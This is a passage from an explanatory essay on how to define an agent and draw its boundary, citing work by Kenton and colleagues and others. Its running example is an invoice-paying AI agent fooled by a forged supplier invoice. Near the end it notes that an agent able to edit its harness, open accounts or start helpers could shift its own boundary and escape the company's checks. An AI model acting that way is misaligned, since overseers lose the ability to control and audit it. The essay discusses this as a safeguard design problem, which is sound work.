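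The signals between an agent and its environment don't identify which one is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from histories to actions and an environment as a function from histories to observations. Swapping the names of the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. From the bank's side, payment requests are observations, confirmations are actions, and the invoice agent is part of the environment.

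### Testing for an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to distinguish agents from other systems by experiment. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

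0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30. If the experimenters then usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse switches to going left once it has had time to learn this, it was acting for the sake of the cheese. They can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it aimed for, and see whether it starts aiming the other way.

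A thermostat fails this test on its own. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is too cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because the finished system usually doesn't adapt but the system together with its training does.

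For some changes, the invoice agent probably passes without retraining, but this may depend on how it learns about the change. If the payment tool's description now lists amounts in cents, a capable model will ask for 120,000 instead of 1,200. If the bank changes the unit without telling anyone, the agent will keep asking for 1,200, at least until it sees the result.

The result also depends on what the experimenters include in their model. Kenton and colleagues show that if the experimenters leave out what a system is pursuing, the test will identify something that causes it as the goal instead. For example, if the model includes "the agent marks the invoice as paid" but not "the supplier receives the money", marking the invoice would look like the agent's goal.

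Abel and colleagues generalise this. They argue that calling something an agent requires choosing a boundary, a way to decide what causes its actions, a rule for which goals are meaningful, and a standard for which changes count as adapting. They call these choices a reference frame, and say that a thermostat can be an agent in one frame but not in another. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later work.

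In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed qualities that make a system goal-directed. Kenton and colleagues summarise them as self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their results), scale, coherence and flexibility. They consider this a much stronger idea of agency than their own, and think that each item is open to interpretation. A system can have each quality to some degree, and a combination can have more of them than its components do. For example, the invoice agent's model keeps nothing from one run to the next, so if the agent follows a dispute with a supplier over several weeks, its coherence comes from the model, the harness and the stored notes together.

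### Drawing the line around the invoice agent

One reply is that a boundary can be useful even if others are possible. A doctor may treat the heart as a separate organ or as part of the circulation, depending on the illness. To test this on the invoice agent, suppose again that it has paid 1,200 euros to a criminal who sent a false invoice in the furniture supplier's name. The table shows four places to draw the boundary.

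| Inside the line | Where the fault appears | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| the language model | input data: the model received a false account number | send the model the confirmed number as well |
| the model and the harness | code: nothing compared the two account numbers | add the comparison to the harness |
| the model, the harness and the company's accounts | interface: the bank account could pay anyone | restrict payments to listed suppliers |
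| all of these and the staff in charge | goal: nobody had asked for checks on new bank details | require a telephone call before the first payment |

The same payment can be described as a fault in any of the four parts, which suggests that a fault does not inherently belong to one part. The four descriptions are consistent about what happened, and each suggests a repair that would have stopped the payment. Where an investigator draws the line between the parts also determines who appears to be at fault. A model developer who prefers the first line can blame the company's data, while the company can blame the developer for a model that treated a forged letterhead as genuine. An investigator should therefore choose the line before assigning fault, and keep to it.

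Some ways of drawing the line around an agent are wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two components, a critic that predicts the reward for each action and an actor that uses those predictions to choose what to do. If a researcher counts only the critic as an agent, its sole aim seems to be accurate prediction, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. A model with two agents describes the system correctly, and so does a simpler one that treats both components as a single agent. Their experiments can rule out the critic-only model but don't distinguish between the other two.

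Redrawing the line between a system and its environment can change which statements about the system are true, even though it doesn't change how the system runs. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) examines this for reinforcement learning, where a step that prepares the data can count as part of the agent or of the environment. Many learning algorithms behave identically either way, but many mathematical analyses of them rely on assumptions that hold for only one of the two choices.

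The same is true of claims about the invoice agent. If the harness rejects any payment above the order amount, "the agent never overpays an order" is true of the model and harness together but false of the model alone. The bank's limit of $30,000 in three hours caps the loss as long as the line is drawn somewhere between the model and the agent's bank account. If the system also includes the staff, the limit no longer caps the loss, because an employee can pay from the company's main account.

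So the reply works for the invoice agent as long as the line stays where the company drew it. The company can help by choosing a line that few channels cross, recording everything that crosses it, and keeping the permissions where the agent can't change them. If the agent can open accounts, edit the harness or start helpers, it can move the line. Demski and Garrabrant's objection then becomes a practical problem, because the company has to find out what the agent currently consists of before it can check any of the parts.
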